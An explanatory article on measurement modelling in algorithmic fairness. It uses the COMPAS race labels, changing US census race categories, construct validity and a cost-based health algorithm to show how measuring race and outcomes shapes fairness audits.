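# Measurement modelling in algorithmic fairness and the measurement of race

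## Why fairness audits depend on how groups are measured

Algorithmic fairness is the study of whether software that makes or guides decisions about people, such as whom to lend to or whom to release before trial, puts some groups at a disadvantage. Researchers need to know which group each person belongs to. This is difficult for race because someone has to decide what race means for the purpose at hand and then how to record it. Social scientists address such problems with measurement modelling, in which they write down how the recorded data relate to the concept they represent and then test the assumptions linking the two.

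The field's best-known dataset, the criminal records of Broward County, Florida, illustrates the difficulty. In 2016 Julia Angwin, Jeff Larson and other journalists at ProPublica used those records to study COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores defendants from one to ten on their risk of reoffending. They reported that COMPAS wrongly predicted reoffending more often for Black defendants than for white ones. Northpointe, the tool's developer, reanalysed the data and defended COMPAS, and researchers still dispute whether it is fair.

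COMPAS does not take race as an input. The journalists got each defendant's race from the Broward County Sheriff's Office, whose files classified people as Black, white, Hispanic, Asian or Native American, with 343 cases marked "Other". Hanna, Denton and colleagues (2020) report in *Towards a Critical Race Methodology in Algorithmic Fairness* that when they corresponded with Larson, one of the journalists, in 2019, he did not know how the office had assigned these categories.

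Police forces record race in different ways, according to Hanna and colleagues: some ask the person, some copy the entry from a state record, and some have an officer or clerk judge by looking. The sociologist Pamela Oliver, who studies imprisonment in Wisconsin, told them that a person's recorded race can change from one record to another within a single jurisdiction. So the most famous argument in the field compares racial groups, but nobody in the argument can explain how people were assigned to them.

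### Splitting people into groups and comparing them

A fairness auditor sorts people by a protected attribute, then compares what happened to each group. A protected attribute is a characteristic, such as race or sex, that discrimination law or a fairness test covers. A disparity is a difference between groups in an outcome or an error rate. *Racial categories in machine learning* (Benthall and Haynes, 2018) gives the usual notation: $A$ is the protected attribute, $Y$ is what actually happened (here, whether police arrested the person again) and $\hat{Y}$ is the algorithm's prediction. For two groups, numbered 1 and 2, three common fairness criteria are as follows.

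- **Demographic parity:** the algorithm flags the same share of each group, $P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=1) = P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=2)$.
- **Equal error rates:** among people with the same actual outcome $y$, it flags the same share of each group, $P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=1, Y=y) = P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=2, Y=y)$.
- **Calibration:** among people with the same prediction $s$, the same share of each group goes on to rearrest, $P(Y=1 \mid A=1, \hat{Y}=s) = P(Y=1 \mid A=2, \hat{Y}=s)$.

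Benthall and Haynes also define equality of opportunity, a looser form of the second criterion that requires the match only among people with $Y=1$.

All of these formulas contain $A$, so an auditor needs $A$ even when the algorithm does not use it. Keeping race out of the algorithm, an approach called fairness through unawareness, does not guarantee that its errors will be equal across races. COMPAS had no race input, but its errors still differed by race because other facts about the defendants were correlated with race. Nobody could have discovered this without a race column in the data.

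The result of a fairness audit can depend on how the values of $A$ were recorded, though fairness researchers have mostly taken those values as given. Suppose an algorithm scores 200 people, and two clerks independently record which of two groups each person belongs to. The first clerk asks people. The second goes by appearance, and assigns to Group 2 twenty people who told the first clerk they belonged to Group 1. The algorithm flagged all twenty as high risk.

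| | Group 1, first clerk | Group 2, first clerk | Group 1, second clerk | Group 2, second clerk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 100 | 100 | 80 | 120 |
| Flagged | 50 (50%) | 20 (20%) | 30 (38%) | 40 (33%) |
| Flagged, among those not rearrested | 10 of 50 (20%) | 4 of 68 (6%) | 6 of 46 (13%) | 8 of 72 (11%) |
| Not flagged, among those rearrested | 10 of 50 (20%) | 16 of 32 (50%) | 10 of 34 (29%) | 16 of 48 (33%) |
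| Rearrested, among those flagged | 40 of 50 (80%) | 16 of 20 (80%) | 24 of 30 (80%) | 32 of 40 (80%) |
| Rearrested, among those not flagged | 10 of 50 (20%) | 16 of 80 (20%) | 10 of 50 (20%) | 16 of 80 (20%) |

On the first clerk's record, the algorithm is calibrated but fails the other two criteria badly. Among people who are not rearrested, members of Group 1 are more than three times as likely to get a false alarm as members of Group 2. On the second clerk's record, the gap in false alarms shrinks from 14 percentage points to 2, and the gap in missed rearrests from 30 points to about 4, although the algorithm, the people and the arrests are the same. Calibration holds under both clerks because the twenty people have the same rearrest rate as the other flagged people in either group.

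This is an extreme case. If the twenty had been representative of Group 1, with half of them flagged and half not, the gap in false alarms would have narrowed only from 14 points to 12. The effect depends on whether the people whose label is in doubt differ from the rest in their scores or outcomes. In criminal records, they may well differ. Hanna and colleagues cite research in which the race people reported for themselves shifted with their arrest records. No one can check this for Broward County, because the data contain only one label per person and no record of its source.

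Benthall and Haynes conclude that the process that produces racial statistics deserves as much rigour and scepticism as the algorithm. They also make the stronger claim that racial bias is far more likely to enter through human judgments about the data than through the model. The Broward records cannot show whether this is true, for the reason Larson gave.

### Socially constructed, and real in its effects

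Most social scientists would say that race is socially constructed, and that people therefore have no true race of the kind needed to correct errors in the race column. Hanna and colleagues, following the philosopher Ian Hacking, take social construction to mean that political power, conquest and particular events created racial categories, and that a different history could have produced different ones.

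In the United States, for example, Congress restricted naturalisation from 1790 to any "free white person", and the courts had to decide who was white. Benthall and Haynes recount two of the resulting cases. In 1922 the Supreme Court turned down Takao Ozawa, a Japanese man, ruling that he was "clearly of a race which is not Caucasian". A year later it turned down Bhagat Singh Thind, who was born in Punjab, accepting that he was Caucasian but holding that he was not white. In modern terms, the Court had changed its operationalisation of whiteness between the two cases, meaning the procedure it used to turn the idea into a recorded value.

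Both men lost their claim to citizenship. A category that people invented can still determine where people live, whether they can vote and how the police treat them. These effects are the reason for auditing algorithms by race. Hanna and colleagues insist that race "still has power" and that researchers cannot simply stop measuring it.

For an auditor, this means racial statistics have no stable "ground truth", as Benthall and Haynes put it. Narrower questions do have answers, such as which box a person ticked for race or which race an officer took him to be, but the answers may differ for the same person.

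### The official American categories

Many American datasets take their racial schema (the set of categories and the rule for assigning people to them) from the federal government, which has changed it often. The first census, in 1790, separated free white people from "all other free persons" and slaves. The 1870 and 1880 censuses counted "mulattoes", and the 1890 census added "quadroons". By 1930, the census had dropped both terms and classified anyone with any African ancestry as "Negro".

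The largest change was in who assigned the categories, not in the categories themselves. Until 1950, census-takers generally recorded observed race, the race other people take someone to be. In 1960 the Census Bureau began asking people to identify their own race, because the 1950 count had missed many non-white people and the civil rights movement was pressing for reform. The census then recorded racial self-classification, the category a person chooses on a form with fixed options. Hanna and colleagues quote the sociologist Matthew Snipp, who called the switch a "fundamental redefinition of race". Although the column heading stayed the same, anyone who compares racial groups across the two periods is comparing two different measures.

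In 1977 the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House agency that sets federal statistical standards, issued Directive No. 15. According to Hanna and colleagues, it defined five groups: American Indians and Alaska Natives, Asians and Pacific Islanders, non-Hispanic Blacks, non-Hispanic whites, and Hispanics. State agencies, companies and schools copied the scheme. The five named categories in the Broward County files match it almost one for one, and Hanna and colleagues suspect they came from it. If so, the county was using a scheme that OMB had already replaced in 1997. The revision gave Native Hawaiians and other Pacific Islanders their own category, made Hispanic origin an ethnicity separate from race, and let people choose more than one race.

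The current version comes from OMB (2024). Forms that follow it have a single question, "What is your race and/or ethnicity?", and the answers now include "Hispanic or Latino" and "Middle Eastern or North African" alongside "White" and "Asian". Under the 1997 rules, agencies had to count people who gave a Middle Eastern or North African origin as white. According to Michigan Public's *Trump officials propose sweeping changes to the census that would reshape voting maps* (2026), the main motive for the single question was that so many Latinos had been answering the old race question with "Some other race" that the data were too vague for enforcing anti-discrimination law. Some researchers objected that a combined question blurs race and ethnicity and could hide Afro-Latinos in the statistics, and the wording of a race question does affect the counts. OMB wrote in the notice that the categories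 are "sociopolitical constructs" and do not define race biologically or genetically.

At the end of 2026 this standard is official policy, but much of the government has yet to adopt it. OMB (2025) moved the deadline for all federal forms to comply from March to September 2029. OMB (2026) gave agencies until March 2027 to submit their plans for the change, the second such extension. Some agencies have already switched. The Census Bureau had planned to switch its largest survey, the American Community Survey, in 2027. *Census Bureau Quietly Scraps Plan for Improved Data Collection on Race and Ethnicity* (Talking Points Memo, 2026) reports that the Bureau went back to the 1997 standards for the 2027 survey in a notice of 11 May 2026. Because two federal schemas are in use, an American of Lebanese descent can be recorded as white in one dataset and Middle Eastern in another after reporting the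 same family origins in both.

In September 2026 the Census Bureau proposed to stop asking about race and ethnicity in the 2030 census, saying that the count "should be colorblind" (*Decennial Census of the Population of Americans*, 2026). The American Community Survey and other surveys could still include these questions. Contreras (2026), in *Fight over race questions intensifies ahead of 2030 Census deadline*, notes that the bureau could also take race from existing government records, and that it has not explained whether these would replace people's own answers. If they did, the change of 1960 would be partly reversed, because a person's race in the census would be whatever an earlier form or official had recorded.

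Public comment closed on 2 November with 149,928 submissions. In early December the timeline kept by Hands Off Our Census (2026), a consortium formed in response to the proposal, listed no final rule. The bureau must send Congress its list of census topics by 1 April 2027.

Many other statistics depend on how the census counts each group, because they use census totals as denominators. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Public Health Cost of Eliminating Race and Ethnicity Data* (2026) gives the example of heart disease, which killed about 85,000 Black and 520,000 white Americans in 2023. A fair comparison requires the size of each population and its ages, since white Americans are older on average. Although far more white Americans died, the age-adjusted death rate was 21% higher for Black Americans.

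### Two papers on the problem

Two papers brought these questions into fairness research, and most later work starts from one or the other. In *Measurement and Fairness* (2021, first posted in 2019), Jacobs and Wallach argue that many of the harms people blame on algorithms come from a mismatch between a construct and the way a system measures it. A construct is an idea, such as risk or socioeconomic status, that nobody can observe directly. Hanna and colleagues argue that fairness researchers wrongly treat race as a fixed attribute of individuals. In their view, institutions and social relations produce race, and it has several dimensions that call for different measures.

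Jacobs and Wallach examine the COMPAS risk score and ask whether a prediction of rearrest is a sound measure of the risk that someone will reoffend, while Hanna and colleagues examine the race column in the data. A race label is also a measurement of something that nobody can observe directly, so the tests that Jacobs and Wallach propose for the score apply to the label as well.

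## Constructs, measures and the models that link them

To test a race label as a measurement, a researcher first has to separate the construct, the idea behind the label, from the values recorded in the data. An operationalisation is the procedure for getting from the construct to those values, such as a questionnaire with a scoring rule. A latent variable represents the construct mathematically. Each person has a value on this variable, but the data contain no column for it. Measurement error is the difference between a recorded value and the true value of what the researcher was trying to record. Jacobs and Wallach define a measurement model as a statistical model that links latent variables to observable data.

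A proxy is something observable that researchers use in place of the construct. Income, for example, is a common proxy for socioeconomic status. Even if everyone's income were recorded without error, the figures might still be a poor guide to status. Jacobs and Wallach use two simple cases, height and socioeconomic status, to show how to separate recording errors from a poor choice of proxy.

### Height, and when averaging helps

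Even for height, someone has to decide what counts. Shoes and hair add to the space a person needs, which may matter to a designer, and sitting height may be more relevant for someone who uses a wheelchair. Suppose the researcher settles on the distance from the soles of the feet to the top of the head when standing upright. The $n$th measurement of a person is then

$$\hat{h}_n = h + \epsilon_n,$$

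where $h$ is the person's true height and $\epsilon_n$ is the error in that measurement. A common assumption is that the errors follow a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a small variance $\sigma^2$. If they are also independent of each other, the average of $N$ measurements has a typical error of $\sigma/\sqrt{N}$. With a ruler that is typically off by 1 cm, taking 25 readings cuts the typical error to 0.2 cm, and the average gets ever closer to $h$ as the readings accumulate.

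Averaging does not correct errors that tend in the same direction. If the first centimetre of the ruler has worn off, every reading is about a centimetre too high, and so is the average of a thousand readings.

Online dating profiles have this problem, and the lean differs by group. Hancock, Toma and Ellison, in *The Truth about Lying in Online Dating Profiles*, compared the profiles of 80 daters with their actual height, weight and age. Jacobs and Wallach take their example from *Separating Fact From Fiction*, by the same three researchers: both men and women overstated their height, but men did so more often and by more. For a person in group $g$, the equation becomes

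$$\hat{h}_n = h + b_g + \epsilon_n,$$

where $b_g$ is the average exaggeration in that group. Say that men are really 13 cm taller than women on average, and that men add 2 cm to their profiles and women add 0.5 cm (these figures are invented). The profiles will show a gap of 14.5 cm, and collecting a million more of them will not remove the extra 1.5 cm. If both sexes had added 2 cm, every height would be wrong but the gap between the averages would be right. For anyone comparing groups, then, an error that everyone shares can be less harmful than a smaller one that differs by group. This cancelling works for differences between averages but generally not for cut-offs, such as the share of each group over 180 cm.

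Errors in categories behave differently from errors in numerical measurements. For a race label, the counterpart of $\epsilon_n$ is the probability that someone who belongs under one label is recorded under another. Suppose that two groups are the same size, and that 10% of each, chosen at random, have the other group's label. A real gap of 10 percentage points in some outcome will then look like a gap of 8, because each labelled group contains some members of the other. Adding more people does not correct this, even though the mistakes are random. If the mistakes are related to the outcome, the measured gap can shrink further, grow or change direction. All this assumes that each person has a correct label, which may not be true of race.

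### Income as a stand-in for socioeconomic status

Socioeconomic status means a person's social and economic position relative to others. Write $s$ for a person's status, $i$ for their actual income and $\hat{i}$ for the income on record. A researcher who uses the income column as a measure of status makes two assumptions:

- $s = i$: status and income are the same thing, apart from the units.
- $\hat{i} = i$: the record of income contains no error.

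Together, these assumptions give $s = \hat{i}$. Most researchers never write this equation down, but they rely on it whenever they treat the income column as status. Jacobs and Wallach point out that other links between status and income are possible. If $i = 4s^2$, someone with four times the income has twice the status. If $i$ is drawn from a normal distribution centred on $s$, people of equal status can have different incomes. The income column looks the same in each case, so researchers cannot use it to determine which assumption is right.

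The second assumption failed in Universal Credit, the British benefits system. According to a Human Rights Watch report cited by Jacobs and Wallach, the system calculated monthly income by adding up the wages paid in a one-month window that began when the person made their claim. If someone received £1,000 on 30 March and another £1,000 on 29 April, both payments could fall in one window. The system would then treat them as earning £2,000 a month and reduce their benefit. Both payments were recorded correctly, but it was a mistake to assume that the total for one window was a monthly wage.

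The first assumption fails for an artist with a large inheritance and little income. More troublingly, different proxies for status can give opposite answers. Antonoplis (2022), in *Studying Socioeconomic Status*, reviewed 152 psychology articles published between 2000 and 2019. About 80% gave no theoretical definition of socioeconomic status, and together the articles used 147 different procedures to measure it. In 2016, Americans with higher incomes were more likely to vote for Donald Trump, while those with more education were more likely to vote for Hillary Clinton. People with higher incomes also reported less stress while people with more education reported more, so if income and education both measure status, high status is associated with both less stress and more.

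Some researchers avoid choosing between income and education by asking people to place themselves on a picture of a ladder that represents society. Antonoplis notes that Black Americans place themselves higher on this ladder, on average, than white Americans, although they score lower on education, employment and income. An auditor comparing Black and white loan applicants of equal status would therefore match different people depending on the measure of status used.

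### Four levels, from an idea to a score

When two researchers disagree about someone's status, they may mean different things by the word or measure the same thing differently. The political scientists Adcock and Collier (2001), in *Measurement Validity*, offer a four-level scheme for telling these disagreements apart. The background concept is the whole range of meanings people attach to an idea. The systematised concept is the specific version a researcher adopts, usually with an explicit definition. Indicators are the procedures for scoring or classifying cases, and scores are the results. The table applies the scheme to their main example, democracy, and to an imaginary jail that records race.

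| Level | Democracy | Race in an imaginary jail's files |
|---|---|---|
| Background concept | Everything people mean by democracy | Everything people mean by race |
| Systematised concept | Free elections in which all adults can vote | The race that an officer takes the person to be |
| Indicator | A rule for scoring countries out of 10 | The booking officer picks one of six categories |
| Score | 5 for Mexico before 2000 | "Hispanic" in one person's file |

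Mistakes can enter at each step down, as when a sound definition is paired with an indicator that does not match it. The sociologist Pamela Paxton found that several well-known scholars included universal suffrage in their definitions of democracy but used indicators that considered only whether men could vote. Researchers also work back up the levels. Some Latin American countries scored well on democracy because they held free elections, although the army kept control of important areas of policy. The scores looked wrong, so some scholars changed the definition to require that the elected government have real power to rule.

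Adcock and Collier limit validity to the lower three levels, where the question is whether the scores capture the concept as defined. They treat whether the definition is a good one as a separate argument. The complaint that the jail's officers often misjudge how others would see a prisoner therefore concerns the measurement, while the complaint that the jail should have asked the prisoners concerns the concept and would remain even if the officers were better trained. The Broward County file preserves only the scores and the list of categories, so nobody can tell which complaint applies to it.

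### The same levels in tests of generative AI

Wallach and other researchers, many of them at Microsoft Research, have applied this scheme to systems that produce text and images. They first did so in *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge* (2024). Wallach, Desai and colleagues published a longer version, *Position*, in 2025. They argue that qualities such as a tendency to stereotype are as abstract and disputed as democracy, but that developers usually go straight from the background concept to a test.

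Wallach and colleagues' main example is measuring how much a chatbot's output demeans social groups. To systematise this, researchers choose the groups, define "demeaning", and list the language patterns that count, such as comparing a group to animals or to a disease. They also specify how to combine the counts, here by adding them. After that, they build "measurement instruments", which might be guidelines and a team of trained people who mark each pattern in the text. One advantage of this order is that people who cannot read code can still argue about the definition. Members of the groups might object, for instance, that the list leaves out calling disabled people "inspirational".

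StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two widely used tests of stereotyping in language models, skip this step. Both define a stereotype broadly and rely on crowdworkers, people paid online for small tasks, to apply the definition. According to Wallach and colleagues, the workers had to use their own understanding of the term, and they may have disagreed about, for example, whether a true generalisation about a group is a stereotype. Unlike Adcock and Collier, Wallach and colleagues use the tests of validity to question the definition as well as the instrument. This seems better for fairness research, because a bad definition can do as much harm as a careless measurement.

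In *A Shared Standard for Valid Measurement of Generative AI Systems' Capabilities*, Chouldechova, Atalla and colleagues (2024) write every measurement task in the form "measure the [amount] of a [concept] in [instances] from a [population]", and they want all four parts defined with the same care. In their example, the makers of ChatSearch, an imaginary search engine, want to know how common stereotyping is in its answers to ordinary users. If they test it with prompts written to provoke bad answers, they will greatly overestimate the problem, however well they have defined a stereotype. The result can also depend on whether the people labelling an answer see the question that prompted it.

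Researchers still often skip systematisation, the step of defining the construct. Truong, Zimmermann and Heidari (2025), in *Toward Valid Measurement Of (Un)fairness For Generative AI*, find that it is neglected in measuring unfairness in particular. *AI-Assisted Systematization for Evaluating GenAI Systems* (2026) describes it as the step most often left out of current evaluations, and examines whether AI tools could make it easier.

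### Reflective and formative models

A measurement model also has to specify which way the influence runs between a construct and its indicators. In a reflective model, the construct causes the indicators. Antonoplis gives the example of life satisfaction, which leads people to agree with statements such as "The conditions of my life are excellent":

> life satisfaction → answer to statement 1, answer to statement 2, answer to statement 3

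For person $i$ and indicator $j$, the equation is

$$x_{ij} = \lambda_j \eta_i + \epsilon_{ij},$$

where $x_{ij}$ is the answer, $\eta_i$ is the person's life satisfaction, $\lambda_j$ is how strongly that answer depends on it and $\epsilon_{ij}$ is error. The height equation is the special case in which every $\lambda_j$ is 1.

In a formative model, the indicators make up the construct. Stressful events, for example, add up to life stress:

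> divorce, unemployment, widowhood, moving house → life stress

The equation now runs the other way:

$$\eta_i = \beta_1 x_{i1} + \beta_2 x_{i2} + \dots + \beta_J x_{iJ} + \delta_i.$$

Each $\beta_j$ is the contribution of one event, and $\delta_i$ covers everything that the list leaves out.

The difference affects how researchers check a measure. Reflective indicators should correlate because they share a cause, and dropping one mostly makes the measure somewhat less precise. Formative indicators need not correlate. Divorce and moving house both belong in a measure of life stress even if divorced people move no more often than anyone else, and removing unemployment would change what the measure means. A researcher who applies the reflective check to a formative measure will delete the indicators that do not correlate with the rest. The final scale then looks reliable but covers a narrower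 idea under the old name, a result that Kruasom (2026) calls construct drift in *Reflective, formative, hybrid, and composite measurement models in social science research*.

Antonoplis argues that socioeconomic status is formative. Graduating from college raises a person's status, but a rise in status, say from an inheritance, does not give anyone a degree. Formative models are hard to use because the indicators share no common cause, so researchers cannot tell from their correlations how much weight each should get. They have to bring in outcomes that status is supposed to affect, such as depression and helpfulness to others, and choose the weights that best predict what those outcomes have in common. Choosing different outcomes changes the weights, and therefore the meaning of "status". Antonoplis concludes that psychologists should study income, education and the other indicators separately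 instead of trying to measure status as one thing.

Some methodologists go further and argue that formative models are not really measurement, because they confuse a construct with its causes. Kruasom thinks such a model is defensible if the construct is distinct from the listed causes. If the construct is only a weighted total of them, it is better called a composite, and its meaning depends on the chosen items and weights. The count of demeaning phrases is such a composite, with every phrase weighted equally.

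Data alone are often not enough to determine which model is right, because models that assume opposite directions of causation can predict the same correlations. For example, a person's skin colour, the race they select on a form and the race strangers take them to be are correlated, but this does not show that all three reflect a single underlying attribute.

### What a test of prediction misses

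Machine-learning researchers mostly judge a model by training it on some of the labelled cases and checking how well it predicts the labels of the rest. Out-of-sample prediction is a good test of whether the model has found a real pattern in the labels, but not of whether the labels measure what they are meant to measure.

Suppose a developer trains a model to estimate height from photographs, using the heights stated on dating profiles as labels. The model will learn to add the centimetres that men add. It will also do well on the profiles held back for testing, because they contain the same exaggeration. Measuring people's actual heights would expose the problem, but a construct such as the risk of reoffending can't be measured directly. COMPAS could predict arrests perfectly and still mismeasure that risk, because some crimes never lead to an arrest and some arrests are mistaken.

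Measurement modelling adds a written statement of how the label relates to the construct, which researchers can check indirectly through evidence of reliability and validity. This practice is still uncommon in machine learning. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of 445 benchmarks for language models, found widespread gaps in the evidence that they measure what their makers intend. Some researchers have begun to fit explicit measurement models to benchmark results. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) treats scores on many benchmarks as indicators of a few underlying abilities. *AI Cartography* (2026) compares rival theories of how those abilities are organised, and checks whether the scores remain correlated once the model has accounted for the abilities. Any remaining correlation means that the benchmarks share something the theory left out.

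## How to test whether a measure is sound

A ruler with a worn end gives consistent but wrong readings, which social scientists would call reliable but not valid. Reliability is how far repeated measurement of an unchanged thing gives the same result. Construct validity is how far the evidence supports interpreting and using a measure as a measure of the intended construct. Jacobs and Wallach divide construct validity into seven aspects and treat it as a matter of degree. Evidence can make a measure more or less credible, but no single test settles whether it is valid.

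### Reliability: measuring the same thing twice

To assess test-retest reliability, a researcher measures the same people on two occasions between which the construct should not have changed. If each score is a true value plus a random error, the reliability of the scores is

$$\rho = \frac{\sigma_t^2}{\sigma_t^2 + \sigma_\epsilon^2},$$

where $\sigma_t^2$ is the variance of the true values across people and $\sigma_\epsilon^2$ is the variance of the errors. When the errors on the two occasions are independent and equally large, $\rho$ is also the correlation between the two sets of scores. At $\rho = 0.5$, half of the variation in the scores is noise.

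Many American school districts rate teachers with value-added models, which estimate a teacher's effectiveness from changes in students' test scores. Jacobs and Wallach take an example from Cathy O'Neil's book *Weapons of Math Destruction*. Tim Clifford, a New York City teacher with more than 26 years of experience, scored 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next. His teaching is very unlikely to have improved that much. One teacher's scores are not enough to estimate $\rho$, but O'Neil describes large swings as common in these models.

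The developers of Universal Credit, the British benefits system that miscounted monthly wages, could have run a similar check by calculating one claimant's income several times, starting the one-month window on a different day each time. The results would have differed, and the developers could have fixed the fault before anyone lost money.

A change in scores does not always mean that the measure is unreliable, because the construct itself may have changed, as when adults get shorter with age. Jacobs and Wallach leave out inter-rater reliability, the agreement between different people judging the same case, because they consider it less relevant to quantitative models. But it is clearly relevant to a race column that police officers fill in by looking at people.

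### An algorithm that used cost to stand for need

Repeating a measurement does not expose an error that is the same every time. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) found such an error in a commercial algorithm that American health systems use to choose patients for extra care, including dedicated nurses and additional appointments. By industry estimates, tools of this type score about 200 million people a year.

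The health systems want to help the patients who will benefit most, and they assume these are the patients with the greatest need. The algorithm uses a year of insurance claims, including diagnoses, prescriptions and costs but not race, to predict what each patient's care will cost in the following year. At the hospital in the study, patients above the 97th percentile of predicted cost qualified for the programme automatically. Doctors considered other patients above the 55th percentile case by case.

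Obermeyer and colleagues obtained the scores of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients from 2013 to 2015, using the race patients had reported in the hospital's records. They looked at each patient's costs and health in the year the algorithm was predicting. The cost predictions showed little racial bias. Among patients with the top 5% of scores, costs averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for white patients. But Black patients were sicker at the 97th percentile of scores, with an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for white patients.

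The health system spent $1,801 less per year on Black patients than on white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Everyone in the study had insurance, so Obermeyer and colleagues suggest other causes, such as transport, demands from jobs and childcare, distrust of the health system and the way doctors treat Black patients. Because of this spending gap, the algorithm they studied is roughly calibrated by race if the outcome $Y$ is cost, but badly miscalibrated if $Y$ is illness. A fairness audit can go wrong by using a poor measure of the outcome, as well as a poor measure of race.

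To estimate the effect on patients, the researchers simulated a correction by replacing healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The share of Black patients among those who qualified automatically rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. This simulation used patients' actual illnesses, information that no algorithm has in advance, and it exchanged patients only between races. The researchers also trained three new algorithms on the hospital's data, which gives a better idea of what a developer could achieve. The table describes the patients whom each algorithm placed at or above the 97th percentile.

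| Algorithm trained to predict | Their share of all costs | Their share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Number of active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Changing the label nearly doubled the share of Black patients, although race was never an input. The algorithm's maker repeated the analysis on 3.7 million of its own patients and confirmed the bias. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. A new label that combined health with cost reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758.

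### Seven aspects of validity

Could the maker have found the fault earlier? Each of the seven aspects gives a researcher a different question to put to a measure.

| Aspect | Question | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Face validity | Do the results look plausible? | People who know the subject find them absurd |
| Content validity | Does the measure cover the whole construct and nothing else? | Part of the construct is missing, or something irrelevant affects the result |
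| Convergent validity | Does it agree with sound measures of the same construct? | They disagree and nobody can justify the difference |
| Discriminant validity | Does it also capture some other construct? | It tracks the other construct more or less closely than theory predicts |
| Predictive validity | Does it predict related things that its makers did not build into it? | It predicts them badly, or differently for different groups |
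| Hypothesis validity | Does it support well-founded claims about the construct? | The claims fail, or look much weaker, with this measure |
| Consequential validity | What happens when people use it? | Its use causes unacceptable harm |

**Face validity** is whether a measure looks plausible. Cost easily passes this test because sick people generally cost more to treat than healthy ones, but Clifford's jump from 6 to 96 fails it. Passing is weak evidence that a measure is sound, because the test relies on impressions.

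**Content validity.** COMPAS has a content validity problem because its documentation defines recidivism as "a new misdemeanor or felony arrest within two years", which counts arrests rather than crimes. The gap between the two can also differ by group. Suppose 40 of every 100 people in each of two groups reoffend. Police patrol one group's neighbourhoods heavily and arrest 30 of its 40 reoffenders, but arrest only 15 of the 40 in the other group. A model that predicts arrests perfectly will rate the first group as twice as risky, although both groups reoffend at the same rate.

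In *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, Samuel Messick (1995) describes two ways a measure's content can be flawed. Construct underrepresentation means that the measure leaves out part of the construct. Construct-irrelevant variance means that something other than the construct affects the scores, as when pupils who are still learning English score lower on a science test because its wording is difficult. Medical cost has both problems as a measure of need, because it leaves out untreated illnesses and varies with a patient's access to care. A developer could have spotted this without any data by listing everything besides illness that affects a medical bill.

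What counts as irrelevant depends on the construct. Messick notes that skill in communicating mathematical ideas may be irrelevant to mathematical knowledge, but that American teachers' standards include it in the broader idea of "mathematical power".

Jacobs and Wallach also ask whether a model has structural validity, meaning that it gets the form of the relationship right. One value-added model assumes that a student's score is roughly the district average plus the effects of current and past teachers, although the real relationship may be more complicated. The health algorithm's users assumed that a given cost meant the same level of need in every patient.

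**Convergent validity.** Sarah Wysocki, a fifth-grade teacher, got a low value-added score despite excellent reviews from her principal, her colleagues and her students' parents. Such disagreement suggests a fault in the score only if the other measures are sound. Measures can also agree because they share a fault. COMPAS scores, for example, would probably correlate with those of other tools that rely on arrests.

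Comparing the health algorithm with its competitors would have done little to reveal its fault. When the Society of Actuaries evaluated the ten most widely used algorithms, it judged their accuracy by how well they predicted cost. Comparing cost with illness across all patients would not have helped much either, because the two are highly correlated. The fault appears when a researcher compares cost with illness separately for Black and white patients.

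**Discriminant validity.** Socioeconomic status should correlate somewhat with race in the United States because of past and present discrimination. If a measure of status had no correlation with race, or a perfect correlation with gender, it would probably be measuring the wrong thing. Jacobs and Wallach apply this test to the health algorithm, noting that only 18% of the selected patients were Black, which they find surprisingly low given the poorer health of Black Americans. This figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because Black patients made up only about 12% of the sample, so the algorithm selected them at a higher rate than white patients. The $1,801 gap in costs between equally ill Black and white patients is better evidence that cost also reflected access to care.

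**Predictive validity.** Predictive validity is a different test from out-of-sample prediction, on which the algorithm did well because it predicted cost accurately. Its scores also predicted illness fairly well, but Black patients were, on average, sicker than white patients with the same score. This disparity is the clearest evidence of the fault, and anyone with the scores, the patients' races and their medical records could have found it.

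The number of chronic conditions is also a proxy, because a doctor has to diagnose a condition before it appears in the records. If Black patients see doctors less often, the records may understate how ill they are. Obermeyer and colleagues therefore also checked blood pressure readings and laboratory results. At the same score, Black patients had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia.

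**Hypothesis validity.** Researchers have long known that Black Americans are in worse health, on average, than white Americans. A sound measure of need should support this claim. In the hospital's data, the average Black patient had 58% more active chronic conditions than the average white patient but cost only 12% more. A researcher who measured need by cost would have found the expected difference but greatly underestimated it. Income has a similar weakness as a measure of socioeconomic status. It supports the claim that people of low status have worse health, except among groups such as students from wealthy families, who have low incomes and good health.

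**Consequential validity.** White patients got places in the programme while some sicker Black patients missed out. Doctors reviewed the scores but did little to correct this. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with 18.3% if the hospital had picked at random among patients with similar scores. Looking at the consequences would have exposed the fault, but only after patients had missed out on care. Checks of content and of predictions for each race could have come before anyone used the algorithm.

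### Comparing several constructs and several methods

Evidence of convergent and discriminant validity is more informative when researchers collect both together. Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, proposed measuring at least two traits by at least two methods and comparing all the correlations. They reasoned that every score reflects the method as well as the trait. A generous rater, for example, may give someone high marks for everything. Two scores can therefore agree because they share a method, even if neither measures its trait well.

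One of their examples comes from Mayo's study of 166 people, whose peers rated their intelligence and effort. Mayo also had objective measures of both traits. The figures in brackets are reliabilities, and those in bold are correlations between two measures of the same trait by different methods.

| | Intelligence, peer rating | Effort, peer rating | Intelligence, objective | Effort, objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
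| Intelligence, peer rating | (0.85) | | | |
| Effort, peer rating | 0.66 | (0.84) | | |
| Intelligence, objective | **0.46** | 0.29 | – | |
| Effort, objective | 0.46 | **0.40** | 0.10 | – |

Campbell and Fiske set four requirements for such a table:

- **The bold figures should be well above zero.** Both are.
- **They should be higher than the correlations between different traits measured by different methods.** They are not. Peer ratings of intelligence correlate just as strongly with objective effort (0.46) as with objective intelligence.
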